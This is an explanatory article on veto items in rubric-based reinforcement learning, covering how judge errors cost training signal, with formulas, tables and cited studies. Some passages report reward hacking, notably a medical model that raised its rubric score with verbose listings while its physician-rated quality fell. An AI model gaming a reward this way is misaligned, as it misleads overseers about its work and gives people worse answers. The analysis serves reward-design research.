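# Wrongly triggered vetoes in rubric rewards: how judge errors cost training signal and how reliable veto items are chosen

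## Veto items in rubric rewards and the two ways a judge can be wrong

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice, writing essays or following long instructions. Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, usually for one prompt. During training, an automated judge checks each response against the rubric, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number, the reward. The judge is usually another language model, though a simple program can check criteria such as a word limit. Earlier training of this kind relied on tasks where a program could check the answer, by running code or comparing a number with the known answer, and rubrics extend it to tasks where no such check is possible.

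Some rubric criteria are veto items. If the judge reports that a response violated one, the response loses credit it earned on the other criteria, often all of it. Designers use vetoes for faults that other merits should not excuse, like dangerous advice or an attempt to trick the judge. But judges make mistakes, and a good response can lose all its credit if the judge wrongly reports a violation.

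### One training step

Suppose a parent asks what to give a three-year-old with a fever of 39 °C. The rubric has ten criteria. Nine require useful content, such as a suitable medicine, a dose based on the child's weight, advice to give fluids, and the warning signs that call for a doctor. The tenth, which will be the veto item, is "The response does not recommend aspirin". Doctors avoid aspirin in children because of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the liver and brain.

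The model in training first writes several responses to the prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took 16 per prompt from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rubrics of 7 to 20 items. The judge then reads each response and returns one verdict per criterion, 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The standard way to combine the verdicts is a normalized weighted sum:

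r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c₁ to cₖ are the verdicts on the k criteria and w₁ to wₖ are weights for their importance. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that long and short rubrics stay comparable. With equal weights r is simply the share of criteria met, and a response that meets eight of the ten earns 0.8. (Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a formula, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score. A veto in the strict sense needs separate verdicts.)

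The last step is to update the model, and nearly all the systems discussed below do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a response only with the other responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. The same reward of 0.6 can therefore make a response more likely in a weak group and less likely in a strong one. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

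Even a small training run needs many verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and about seven criteria for each response. The judge had to give roughly 95,000 verdicts, which cost about $12. No human checks verdicts at that rate, so the judge's errors go straight into the reward.

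### Why a weighted sum invites compensation

When criterion scores are summed, a response can make up for a serious failure by doing well on easier criteria. An answer that meets all nine useful criteria about the feverish child but also recommends aspirin earns 0.9. A safe answer that leaves out two useful points earns 0.8, so GRPO will push the model harder towards the dangerous answer. Unequal weights do not necessarily help. Gunjal and colleagues gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7, Optional ones 0.3 and Pitfalls, the errors to avoid, 0.9. If the nine useful criteria are split evenly among the first three labels and the aspirin item is a Pitfall, the dangerous answer earns 0.87, while a safe answer that misses two Important points earns 0.80.

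In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out the related weakness that very different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward. If the weights are equal, an answer that misses only the aspirin criterion gets the same reward as one that misses only the fluids criterion.

The best demonstration that models exploit this comes from medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. The model's share of rubric credit on a health benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not get lost in verbose text.

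The incentive was visible before any training. The same study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount. Training on this reward therefore favours listing extra items over working through the hard medical decision.

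The experimenters recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria, word for word, so that a group passed only if every criterion in it held, instead of summing them individually. Language models did the scoring on both measures, so the figures are not clinical outcomes. Still, changing only how the verdicts combine made a large difference, which supports using some kind of gate.

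### The veto formula

A veto blocks compensation by multiplying instead of adding. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, write it compactly:

r_veto = r × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

The first factor, r, is the ordinary reward, in their case the share of criteria met. The factors s₁ to sₘ are the verdicts on the m veto items, each 1 if the response respected the item and 0 if it violated it. The total reward is therefore r if every verdict is 1, and 0 if any verdict is 0. An aggregation rule that multiplies the rest of the reward by 0 or 1 is called a hard gate.

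The table applies the formula to four answers about the feverish child, with equal weights and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Criteria met (of 10) | Recommends aspirin | Reward without veto | Advantage without veto | Reward with veto | Advantage with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | no | 0.8 | +0.63 | 0.8 | +1.10 |
| B | 9 | yes | 0.9 | +1.26 | 0 | −1.61 |
| C | 6 | no | 0.6 | −0.63 | 0.6 | +0.42 |
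| D | 5 | no | 0.5 | −1.26 | 0.5 | +0.08 |

Without the veto, GRPO encourages the aspirin answer (B) the most. With the veto, it encourages A the most and discourages B.

A designer could use a very heavy weight instead of a veto. The aspirin criterion would need 81 times the weight of each other criterion to bring B down to 0.1. The three safe answers would then earn rewards between 0.94 and 0.98, with advantages of 0.63, 0.57 and 0.54. The model would learn to avoid aspirin, but in this group it would learn almost nothing about what makes A better than D. The veto preserves more of the difference between A and D, which is a practical reason to prefer it to a huge penalty.

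*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early use of vetoes in rubric training. In one of its methods for combining scores, failure on a critical dimension can nullify the rewards from all the others. Their example is a rubric that detects reward hacking, meaning tricks that raise the score without improving the response. They built it by collecting responses with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs and sorting the tricks they found into recurring types. They report that later runs with this rubric lasted longer and were more stable.

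CARE adds veto items during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the response seems to have gamed a criterion, the judge either rewrites that criterion or adds a new prohibition that carries a veto. So a language model both writes and applies the veto items, and no one tests an item before it begins to cancel rewards.

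### How much a veto cancels

Designs differ a good deal in what a triggered veto takes away, and the difference decides how much a wrong one costs.

A veto in CARE's formula removes the entire rubric reward. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, splits credit equally between a correct final answer and the positive rubric criteria. A confirmed violation of a pitfall item cancels both. The veto does not affect a separate reward for correct formatting, so a vetoed response can still earn that reward, but nothing for its content.

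Yu and colleagues, who also work with images, veto responses for missing content as well as forbidden content. Their rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional. A response scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. A second gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as repetition loops or mixed languages. If "names a suitable medicine" were an essential criterion in the fever example, an answer that didn't name one would score zero even if it never mentioned aspirin. The judge can also make a different error here, by overlooking something that the response does contain.

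Other designs limit a veto's effect to one part of the score. *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rank possible medical orders, such as tests or prescriptions, for a patient visit. The judge fills in five rubrics (decision, clinical validity, specificity, safety and format), each on a scale from −3 to 3. A failed veto check sets the score of its own rubric to −3 and does not change the other four. Safety has a weight of 2.0 out of a total of 9.5, so a safety veto can remove at most about 21 percent of the full range of the reward.

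*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents, models that act through software tools. If an agent violates a strict criterion, that criterion's dimension receives a penalty score. The safety of tool use has a weight of 3.0 out of 6.0 for harmful requests, so a veto on that dimension alone can still decide half the reward. For harmless requests the weight is only 0.5 out of 4.5. RUBAS is less vulnerable to judge errors than most systems, because ordinary program code checks every criterion except whether the agent refused the request.

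The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is also one of these narrower vetoes. It sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups and gives each group a failure clause, for example that the answer delays urgent care. If the clause applies, the whole group scores zero, but the other groups keep their credit and can still compensate for the loss. The remedy raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well short of the untrained model's 54.1, though with much better coverage of the rubric.

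The all-pass reward is the extreme case, because it multiplies all verdicts together and so turns every criterion into a veto. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team despite the shared surnames, define such a reward for agent tasks. They call it exponentially sparse and did not train a model with it. If a model meets each of ten criteria 80 percent of the time, independently of the rest, it meets all ten only about 11 percent of the time. The four answers in the table would all score zero under this reward, so GRPO would have no difference in reward to learn from.

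Whether a hard gate trains better models than a gentler one depends partly on how often the judge is wrong.

### False vetoes and missed violations

A veto item puts a single question to the judge: did the response commit the violation? The judge can be wrong in two directions. A false veto is a veto on a response that did not commit the violation. A missed violation is a real violation that the judge fails to report. With answers A and B from the fever example, and the CARE formula, the four possible outcomes look like this:

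| | Judge reports a violation | Judge reports no violation |
|---|---|---|
| The response recommends aspirin (B) | Correct veto: reward 0 | Missed violation: reward 1.0 |
| The response does not recommend aspirin (A) | False veto: reward 0 | Correct pass: reward 0.8 |

Suppose answer A contains the sentence "Do not give aspirin to a child", and the judge mistakes this for a recommendation to give it. A's score drops from 0.8 to 0. If the aspirin criterion were an ordinary one, the same mistake would lower the score by only 0.1. If the judge instead misses the violation in answer B, it credits B with all ten criteria and gives the dangerous answer a perfect score.

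The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because their meaning depends on what a check counts as positive. A violation check counts violations as positive, so a false veto is a false positive and a missed violation is a false negative. Research on answer verifiers, programs that decide whether an answer is correct, counts correct answers as positive, so wrongly rejecting a good response is a false negative and giving a bad response undeserved credit is a false positive. Yu and colleagues follow the second convention even though their reward contains vetoes. When they report that their design reduces false positives, they mean that it gives less undeserved credit, which is not evidence about false vetoes. The terms "false veto" and "missed violation" avoid this ambiguity.

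Judge errors are also distinct from faults in the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes this distinction for undeserved credit. Sometimes the training judge marks a criterion as met when stronger judges would not, and sometimes even strong judges, applying the rubric properly, prefer a response that is worse overall. The same distinction applies to vetoes. If the tenth criterion read "The response does not mention aspirin", a perfectly accurate judge would veto answer A because its warning mentions aspirin. The criterion would have to be reworded, since a better judge would still apply the veto.

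Sometimes the judge gives no verdict because the call fails or the output is unreadable, so the system needs a default. *V-Rubrics* counts a pitfall item as not violated when this happens, and the response keeps its credit. A crash of the judging software therefore cannot cause a false veto, but an occasional real violation gets through.

Four rates describe how a veto item performs over many responses. The false-veto rate is the share of non-violating responses on which the item fires. Recall is the share of violating responses on which it fires. The base rate is the share of all responses that commit the violation. Veto precision is the share of triggered vetoes that are correct, and it depends on the other three rates. When violations are rare, even an item with a low false-veto rate can produce more false vetoes than correct ones.

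## Why judges report violations that did not happen

Some false vetoes happen because the judge misreads the item or the response. Others happen because the item forbids something harmless, or because a program recognizes correct content in only one format. A better judge fixes only the misreadings, so a developer who sees vetoes on good responses has to find the cause before choosing a fix.

### Criteria that describe bad behaviour

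A veto item can describe compliance, as in "The response does not recommend aspirin", or a violation, as in "The response recommends aspirin". Rubrics use the violation wording for criteria with negative points, so "met" means that the response did the bad thing. A judge may misapply this wording. After marking nine useful criteria as met for a good answer about the feverish child, it may also mark the aspirin item as met because the answer handled aspirin well, even though the answer did not recommend the drug. The formula then counts a violation and cancels the reward.

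People who write grading prompts expect judges to confuse whether a criterion is met with whether the response is good. The prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* follows the style of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. It instructs the judge to report, for undesirable criteria, "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good or not". In one of its two worked examples, the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response explains photosynthesis in a single sentence. The correct verdict is "false" because the response is concise.

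Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *LEXRUBRIC*. Their benchmark grades answers to Chinese legal questions with 12,337 items written by legal experts, each worth −10 to 10 points. The judge's prompt contains a similar warning with examples, then a separate section on negative criteria, and finally a sentence stating whether the current item is negative.

A negative item often mentions what a good answer would have done, and the judge may grade that part instead of the fault. For example, one item deducts eight points from an answer that accepts a payment between two friends as a loan "without questioning that characterization or providing counterarguments". If an answer does provide counterarguments, a careless judge could mark the item as met because the item mentions them.

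No one has measured how much of the error this confusion causes. Chen and colleagues compared their judge, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts on six models' answers to 50 questions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.36 percent of items. The judge therefore often disagreed with the experts despite the long explanation, but the figure combines positive and negative items, so it can't be used to tell whether polarity was the reason.

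### Requirements that the item does not contain

A judge can also understand which verdict is good and still hold the response to a stricter standard than the rubric item requires. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 2,458 human-labelled cases, each of which checks a single criterion against a research report or the transcript of a coding agent's work. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding transcripts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on criteria that the output met and its accuracy on criteria that the output did not meet.

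The researchers read leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. In partial satisfaction, the judge treats partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In requirement expansion, the judge adds conditions that the criterion does not contain, such as specific wording or reasoning.

Requirement expansion leads to false vetoes when the item describes compliance. Suppose answer C in the fever example never mentions aspirin. It satisfies "The response does not recommend aspirin", but a judge that requires an explicit warning against aspirin would fail it. GPT-5.4 often made related mistakes on coding transcripts, treating optional steps as required and applying rules whose conditions were never met. In the fever example, an item might read "If the child is under three months old, the response sends the parent to a doctor at once". The child is three years old, so the rule does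 not apply, but a judge that misses the condition would veto any answer that recommends care at home.

The same model can be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts and lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on code and strict about facts and formatting in reports. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the kind of output the veto will apply to.

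In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe building a judge for agents that operate a web browser. An early version was too strict and failed many runs over trifles. For example, it flagged an agent's inference that most Coursera courses are free to audit because the agent had no proof. The lead developer then added a general rule that separates nitpicks from critical failures. Without such a rule, a veto item against unsupported claims could fire on many good answers, since most long answers contain some harmless inference.

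Judges also make more mistakes when they check many criteria at once in a long text. In the coding cases, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The effect was small and inconsistent for research reports, which were about a seventh as long. It was also small for the medical answers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where checking each criterion in its own call changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. Checking a veto item separately therefore matters most when the judge reads a long agent transcript.

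### Items that are wrong or too broad

Sometimes the judge applies an item correctly, but the item itself is wrong. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often write "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated and the task does not need. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite, a ticket website, and then find songs by the artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify addresses. An agent that did everything the user asked could still fail these criteria, and would lose all its credit if one it failed were a veto item. The judge's developers roughly estimate that better rubric design alone produced about half of the improvement in its agreement with people.

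Even carefully prepared rubrics can contain faulty criteria. Peng and colleagues took their criteria from datasets with human-validated rubrics, and still removed about 6 percent as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One required "the most up-to-date information" in a task that specified no date. A judge has to guess what such a criterion means, and some guesses will count against good responses.

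Items written by language models may be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. One of these studies examined tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites for coding tasks. In 61.9 percent of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A program usually has to pass every test to earn its reward, so a defective test acts much like a faulty veto item. The rate may not carry over to rubric criteria, which are a different kind of text, but it is a reason for caution about systems like CARE, in which a language model writes new veto items during training.

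References written by humans contain mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62 percent of sampled tasks that ask a model to write database queries. A checker that compares responses with a wrong reference will reject correct responses, even if the comparison is accurate.

### Programs that reject correct answers

Rule-based checkers avoid a language model's misreadings, but they can reject a correct answer because of its form. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is 1/2 and the response gives 0.5, a program that compares the text character by character will mark the response wrong.

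Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, so almost every answer they accept is correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is only 0.86 to 0.93, which means they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, and the checkers reject 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. The survey takes these figures from *From Accuracy to Robustness* by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a different team from the one that wrote about rubric anchors.

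In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues audited about 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Most of these wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

The 7 to 14 percent is a share of the good responses, so it would be the checker's false-veto rate if a rejection cancelled the whole reward. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejections and corresponds to a veto precision of 61.5 percent.

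Much of this error depends on the checker's settings. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

Such errors are systematic. They depend on a feature of the response, in this case its notation, so rerunning the same program gives the same wrong verdict. A keyword check for "aspirin" would veto answer A every time because its warning contains the word.

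A checking program that requires one exact form tends to reject good responses, but one that looks for a few known faults tends to miss other faults. Unit tests, which run code on a few inputs, often accept wrong code because they do not try the inputs that would expose the fault. The program checks in RUBAS examine an agent's actions rather than free text, so the error rates of mathematics checkers are probably a poor guide to theirs.

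### One error that fails several criteria

Criteria often depend on one another. Rosset and colleagues describe a rubric with one criterion for identifying the correct neighbourhood and another for searching for hotels there. An agent that gets the neighbourhood wrong fails both, even if it searched competently in the one it chose. To avoid this, they grade each step by what was reasonable given the information the agent had at that point.

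In one task about the members of two boy bands, the agent had to find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The revised judge deducted points for the wrong choice but not for the next step, in which the agent looked up Timberlake's net worth.

If one of the dependent criteria is a veto item, an ordinary mistake can cancel the whole reward. Suppose the fever rubric has an ordinary criterion that the dose suits the child's weight and a veto item against dangerous doses. An answer correctly states the maximum daily amount of paracetamol, but the judge mistakes it for a single dose. This one misreading makes the answer fail the ordinary criterion and triggers the veto. Someone reading the verdicts may take the failed dose criterion as confirmation of the veto, although it adds no new evidence.

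No one has separately measured how often such chains occur, but Rosset and colleagues tested their finished judge on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts. It wrongly failed 32 percent of the successful runs and passed only 1 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Each verdict covers a whole run, so the 32 percent is closer to the error rate of an all-pass reward than to that of a single veto item.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager, an older judge for web agents, the share of successful runs that it failed rose from 24 to 44 percent. The share of unsuccessful runs that it credited fell from 45 to 10 percent, and its overall agreement with people improved. But a developer who used the upgraded judge as a veto would reject almost twice as many good runs.

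Some of these apparent errors may be correct verdicts. On a second set of runs, outside annotators gave their own verdicts and then read the finished judge's reasoning. They changed 34 verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator thought an agent had found the cheapest used Porsche that met the user's conditions, until the judge's reasoning identified a cheaper one in the search results. The annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, so the true rate of wrong rejections is hard to determine. An audit based on quick human labels can count a correct veto as a false one.

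### When judges flag too much and when too little

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures judge errors on individual rubric criteria most directly. It compares several judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives the errors as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly "met" | Medicine: wrongly "not met" | Science: wrongly "met" | Science: wrongly "not met" |
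|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges said "met" wrongly more often than they said "not met" wrongly. What this means for a veto depends on how the item is worded:

| Wording of the veto item | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|
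| "The response does not recommend aspirin" | Missed violation | False veto |
| "The response recommends aspirin" | False veto | Missed violation |

If the rates carried over unchanged, Qwen3-30B-A3B would cause very few false vetoes with the compliance wording but would miss many violations. With the violation wording, it would wrongly veto about a third of all responses.

Whether they carry over is uncertain, because every criterion in this dataset had a positive weight and most asked for some content to be present. A judge that is simply lenient would report few violations under either wording, but one that matches text to criteria too loosely would find violations as easily as merits.

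The experimenters' analysis of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs points to loose matching. In 36.0 percent of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a compound criterion. In 34.6 percent it treated unstated content as stated, and in 29.4 percent it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. A judge making this last error on the item "The response recommends aspirin" would wrongly veto answer A, which warns against aspirin. It is therefore plausible that judges over-flag items that describe violations, but confirming this would require a test on real prohibitions.

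The effect of telling a judge to be strict also depends on whether the item describes a violation or compliance. Chen and colleagues tell their judge to answer "not met" if the match is too general or takes several steps of inference. This makes a veto less likely when the item describes a violation, but more likely when it describes compliance.

The table can also make wrong rejections look rarer than they are, because its percentages are shares of all verdicts and the untrained model met relatively few criteria. Elsewhere in the same study, the criteria it met carried only about 30 percent of the rubric weight. If it also met 30 percent of the medical criteria in the table, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly failed about 11 percent of those it met (3.2 divided by 30) and wrongly passed about 7 percent of the rest (4.8 divided by 70). For GPT-4o-mini, the figures would be 23 and 15 percent. These rough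 estimates suggest that even a judge that errs mostly by giving undeserved credit can often overlook content that is there. In the design by Yu and colleagues, a response gets zero if the judge overlooks an essential point.

Language-model judges also reject correct answers in mathematics. On one benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model judge had a wrong-acceptance rate of 33.6 percent and a wrong-rejection rate of 16.2 percent. The rule-based checker in the same comparison had no wrong acceptances and a wrong-rejection rate of 10.4 percent. Although the judge leaned towards accepting answers, it still rejected more correct ones than the checker did.

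Language models are often harsher than people when a criterion is a matter of degree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges with human raters on seven sets of texts with graded quality scales. On six sets, every language-model judge gave lower average ratings than people did. The gap was widest for essays by language learners, where 36.3 percent of human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2 percent for any language-model judge. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. The comparison did not involve vetoes, but a veto item such as "The response is poorly organized" requires the same kind of judgement, so a harsh judge would probably trigger it too often.

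Wrong rejections are concentrated on some prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 0.6 percent of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter. They also cite evidence that a rule-based checker's failures tend to occur together among the eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may partly explain this. A veto item can therefore look reliable on a sample of easy prompts and still reject many good responses to hard ones.

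## How a small error rate becomes a large distortion of the reward

A false veto removes a response's entire reward, while a wrong verdict on an ordinary criterion removes only that criterion's share, so the same error rate does much more damage on a veto item. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly reports a violation in 3 percent of clean responses and catches 90 percent of real violations, which is better than many real judges do.

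### The cost of one wrong verdict

In the fever example, answer A loses 0.1 of its 0.8 to one wrong ordinary verdict and all of it to a false veto.

Write f for the probability of an error and L for the loss it causes. The expected loss is fL, and the variance of the reward is f(1 − f)L². Variance measures how widely the reward scatters around its average, and its square root is the standard deviation. With f = 3 percent, the two kinds of error compare as follows:

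| Wrong verdict on | Loss per error | Expected loss | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary criterion | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |
| a veto item | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.0186 | 0.136 |

The expected loss is 8 times as large for the veto item, and the variance is 64 times as large because the formula squares the loss. Both ratios hold at any error rate, as long as it is the same for both items.

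A wrong verdict on an ordinary criterion lowers the reward by that criterion's share of the total weight, while a false veto removes the whole reward r. With K equally weighted criteria, the loss from a false veto is rK times as large, where rK is the number of criteria the response meets. A false veto therefore removes more reward from an excellent response than from a poor one. Long rubrics widen the difference between the two kinds of error. The HealthBench rubrics used in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) average 11.48 criteria. With equal weights, a response that met 80 percent of them would lose about nine times as much to a false veto as to an ordinary error.

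The random variation that false vetoes add to the reward does more harm than the average loss. If false vetoes occur at random, the average reward of every clean response shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f, or 0.97. This does not change the order of the averages, and GRPO only compares responses with one another. But the judge normally scores each response only once, so answer A gets either 0.8 or 0. The standard deviation of that reward is 0.136, which is larger than the 0.1 difference between two responses when one meets one more criterion than the other.

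A weighted sum keeps the scatter small because errors on different criteria partly cancel. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors are independent, the variance of the total equals the variance of one verdict divided by an effective number of criteria:

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

For ten equal weights this number is 10. If each of the ten ordinary verdicts had an independent 3 percent error rate, the variance would be about 0.003. A single veto item with the same error rate produces more than six times that. Bhattarai and colleagues add that systematic or correlated errors do not average out. A weighted sum therefore protects less when the judge misreads several criteria for the same reason.

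The formula also shows that a very heavy weight is almost as vulnerable to judge errors as a veto. With the 81-fold weight from the earlier example, the effective number of criteria is 1.2, and one wrong verdict on the aspirin item lowers a safe answer's reward by 0.9.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a response can offset an ordinary deduction by adding more content, but it cannot offset a failure clause within the same group of criteria. Good content therefore cannot reduce the damage from a false veto.

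Some scoring formulas make a wrong veto even more damaging by giving a large bonus for passing. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for professional tasks, gives zero if an answer fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score is 0.40, plus 0.35 times the share of "good-to-have" criteria met, plus 0.25 times the share of "ideal" criteria met. An answer that should pass therefore loses at least 0.40 if the judge wrongly fails it on a mandatory criterion, and a perfect answer loses 1.0. If a task had five good-to-have criteria, wrongly failing an answer on one of them would lower its score by 0.07.

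A system can also cancel a whole reward without veto items. Bhattarai and colleagues set the reward to zero when they cannot parse the judge's output, so a formatting error by the judge has the same effect as a false veto. This is not the case in *V-Rubrics*.

The 3 percent estimate assumes that the item itself is sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge in *CARE* that a veto also amplifies a constraint that the judge specified wrongly. If a new veto item forbids something harmless, the error rate among responses that contain it could be close to 100 percent.

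### Several veto items

Each additional veto item gives the judge another chance to cancel a good response. Suppose a rubric has k veto items, each with false-veto rate f, and the judge's errors on them are independent. A clean response escapes one item with probability 1 − f and escapes all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability of at least one false veto is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 3 percent and five items, the probability of at least one wrongly triggered veto is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1 percent. About one clean response in seven would lose all its credit, although the judge is right about each item 97 percent of the time. The table gives the probability for other values.

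| False-veto rate per item | 1 item | 3 items | 5 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 26.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

If each of k veto items has a small false-veto rate f, the probability that at least one wrongly fires is close to k times f. Doubling the number of items therefore has nearly the same effect as doubling the error rate of each. To keep this probability below 5 percent with five items, a developer would need a false-veto rate of about 1 percent on each.

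Under an all-pass rule, one negative verdict fails a run even if it meets every other criterion. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on everyday tasks, uses this rule. In one task, the agent must find a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at, and must name the files that support its choice on budget and timing. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required files. They received the same grade as a run that recommended a closed restaurant, while an equal-weight sum over the nine criteria would have given them 0.89.

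Those failures may not be judge errors, since the task asked for the files. But a wrong judgment on this one criterion would have changed the result just as much. If a judge had an independent 3 percent chance of wrongly failing each criterion that a run met, a flawless run would fail this task 24 percent of the time. ShellBench also does not pass a run if the judge finds any criterion ambiguous, even when none fails.

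Independent errors are close to the worst case for a given false-veto rate. If the errors never overlapped, five items at 3 percent would veto 15 percent of clean responses, compared with 14.1 percent for independent errors. If the same responses triggered all five items, the total would be just 3 percent, because one veto already removes all of a response's credit. Real errors probably fall in between. Suppose that for half of the clean responses, the five verdicts rest on one shared reading and are all right or all wrong together, while for the other half they are independent. The judge then wrongly vetoes about 8.6 percent of clean responses.

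Such overlap seems likely because some texts are hard to judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language-model judges were wrong on the same 51 items, or 5.1 percent, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The amount of overlap may differ for veto items, where one judge answers several questions instead of several judges answering the same one.

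When several judge errors fall on the same response, they add up in a weighted sum and increase the scatter of the reward. With vetoes, this overlap reduces the number of responses that lose their credit, but it also makes the errors less random. If all five items wrongly fire on answers that contain a warning about aspirin, fewer answers lose their credit than if the items misfired on different answers, but every answer that loses it contains the warning.

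### Rare violations

How many vetoes are correct depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. With b for the base rate, the formula is

veto precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

In the denominator, the first term counts correct vetoes and the second counts false ones. The table applies the formula to 10,000 responses, with recall still at 90 percent and the false-veto rate at 3 percent.

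| Responses that violate the item | Correct vetoes | False vetoes | Missed violations | Veto precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 240 | 200 | 88% |
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 100 | 77% |
| 5% | 450 | 285 | 50 | 61% |
| 1% | 90 | 297 | 10 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 300 | 1 | 3% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. About seven of every eight vetoes are correct at a base rate of 20 percent, but more than three quarters are false at 1 percent. Below a base rate of about 3.2 percent, the item cancels more good responses than bad ones.

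Successful training moves a model down this table. As the model learns to avoid the violation, correct vetoes become rare, while false vetoes rise slightly because there are more clean responses to misjudge. An item whose vetoes were mostly correct at the start of a run can end up producing mostly false ones, even if neither the item nor the judge has changed.

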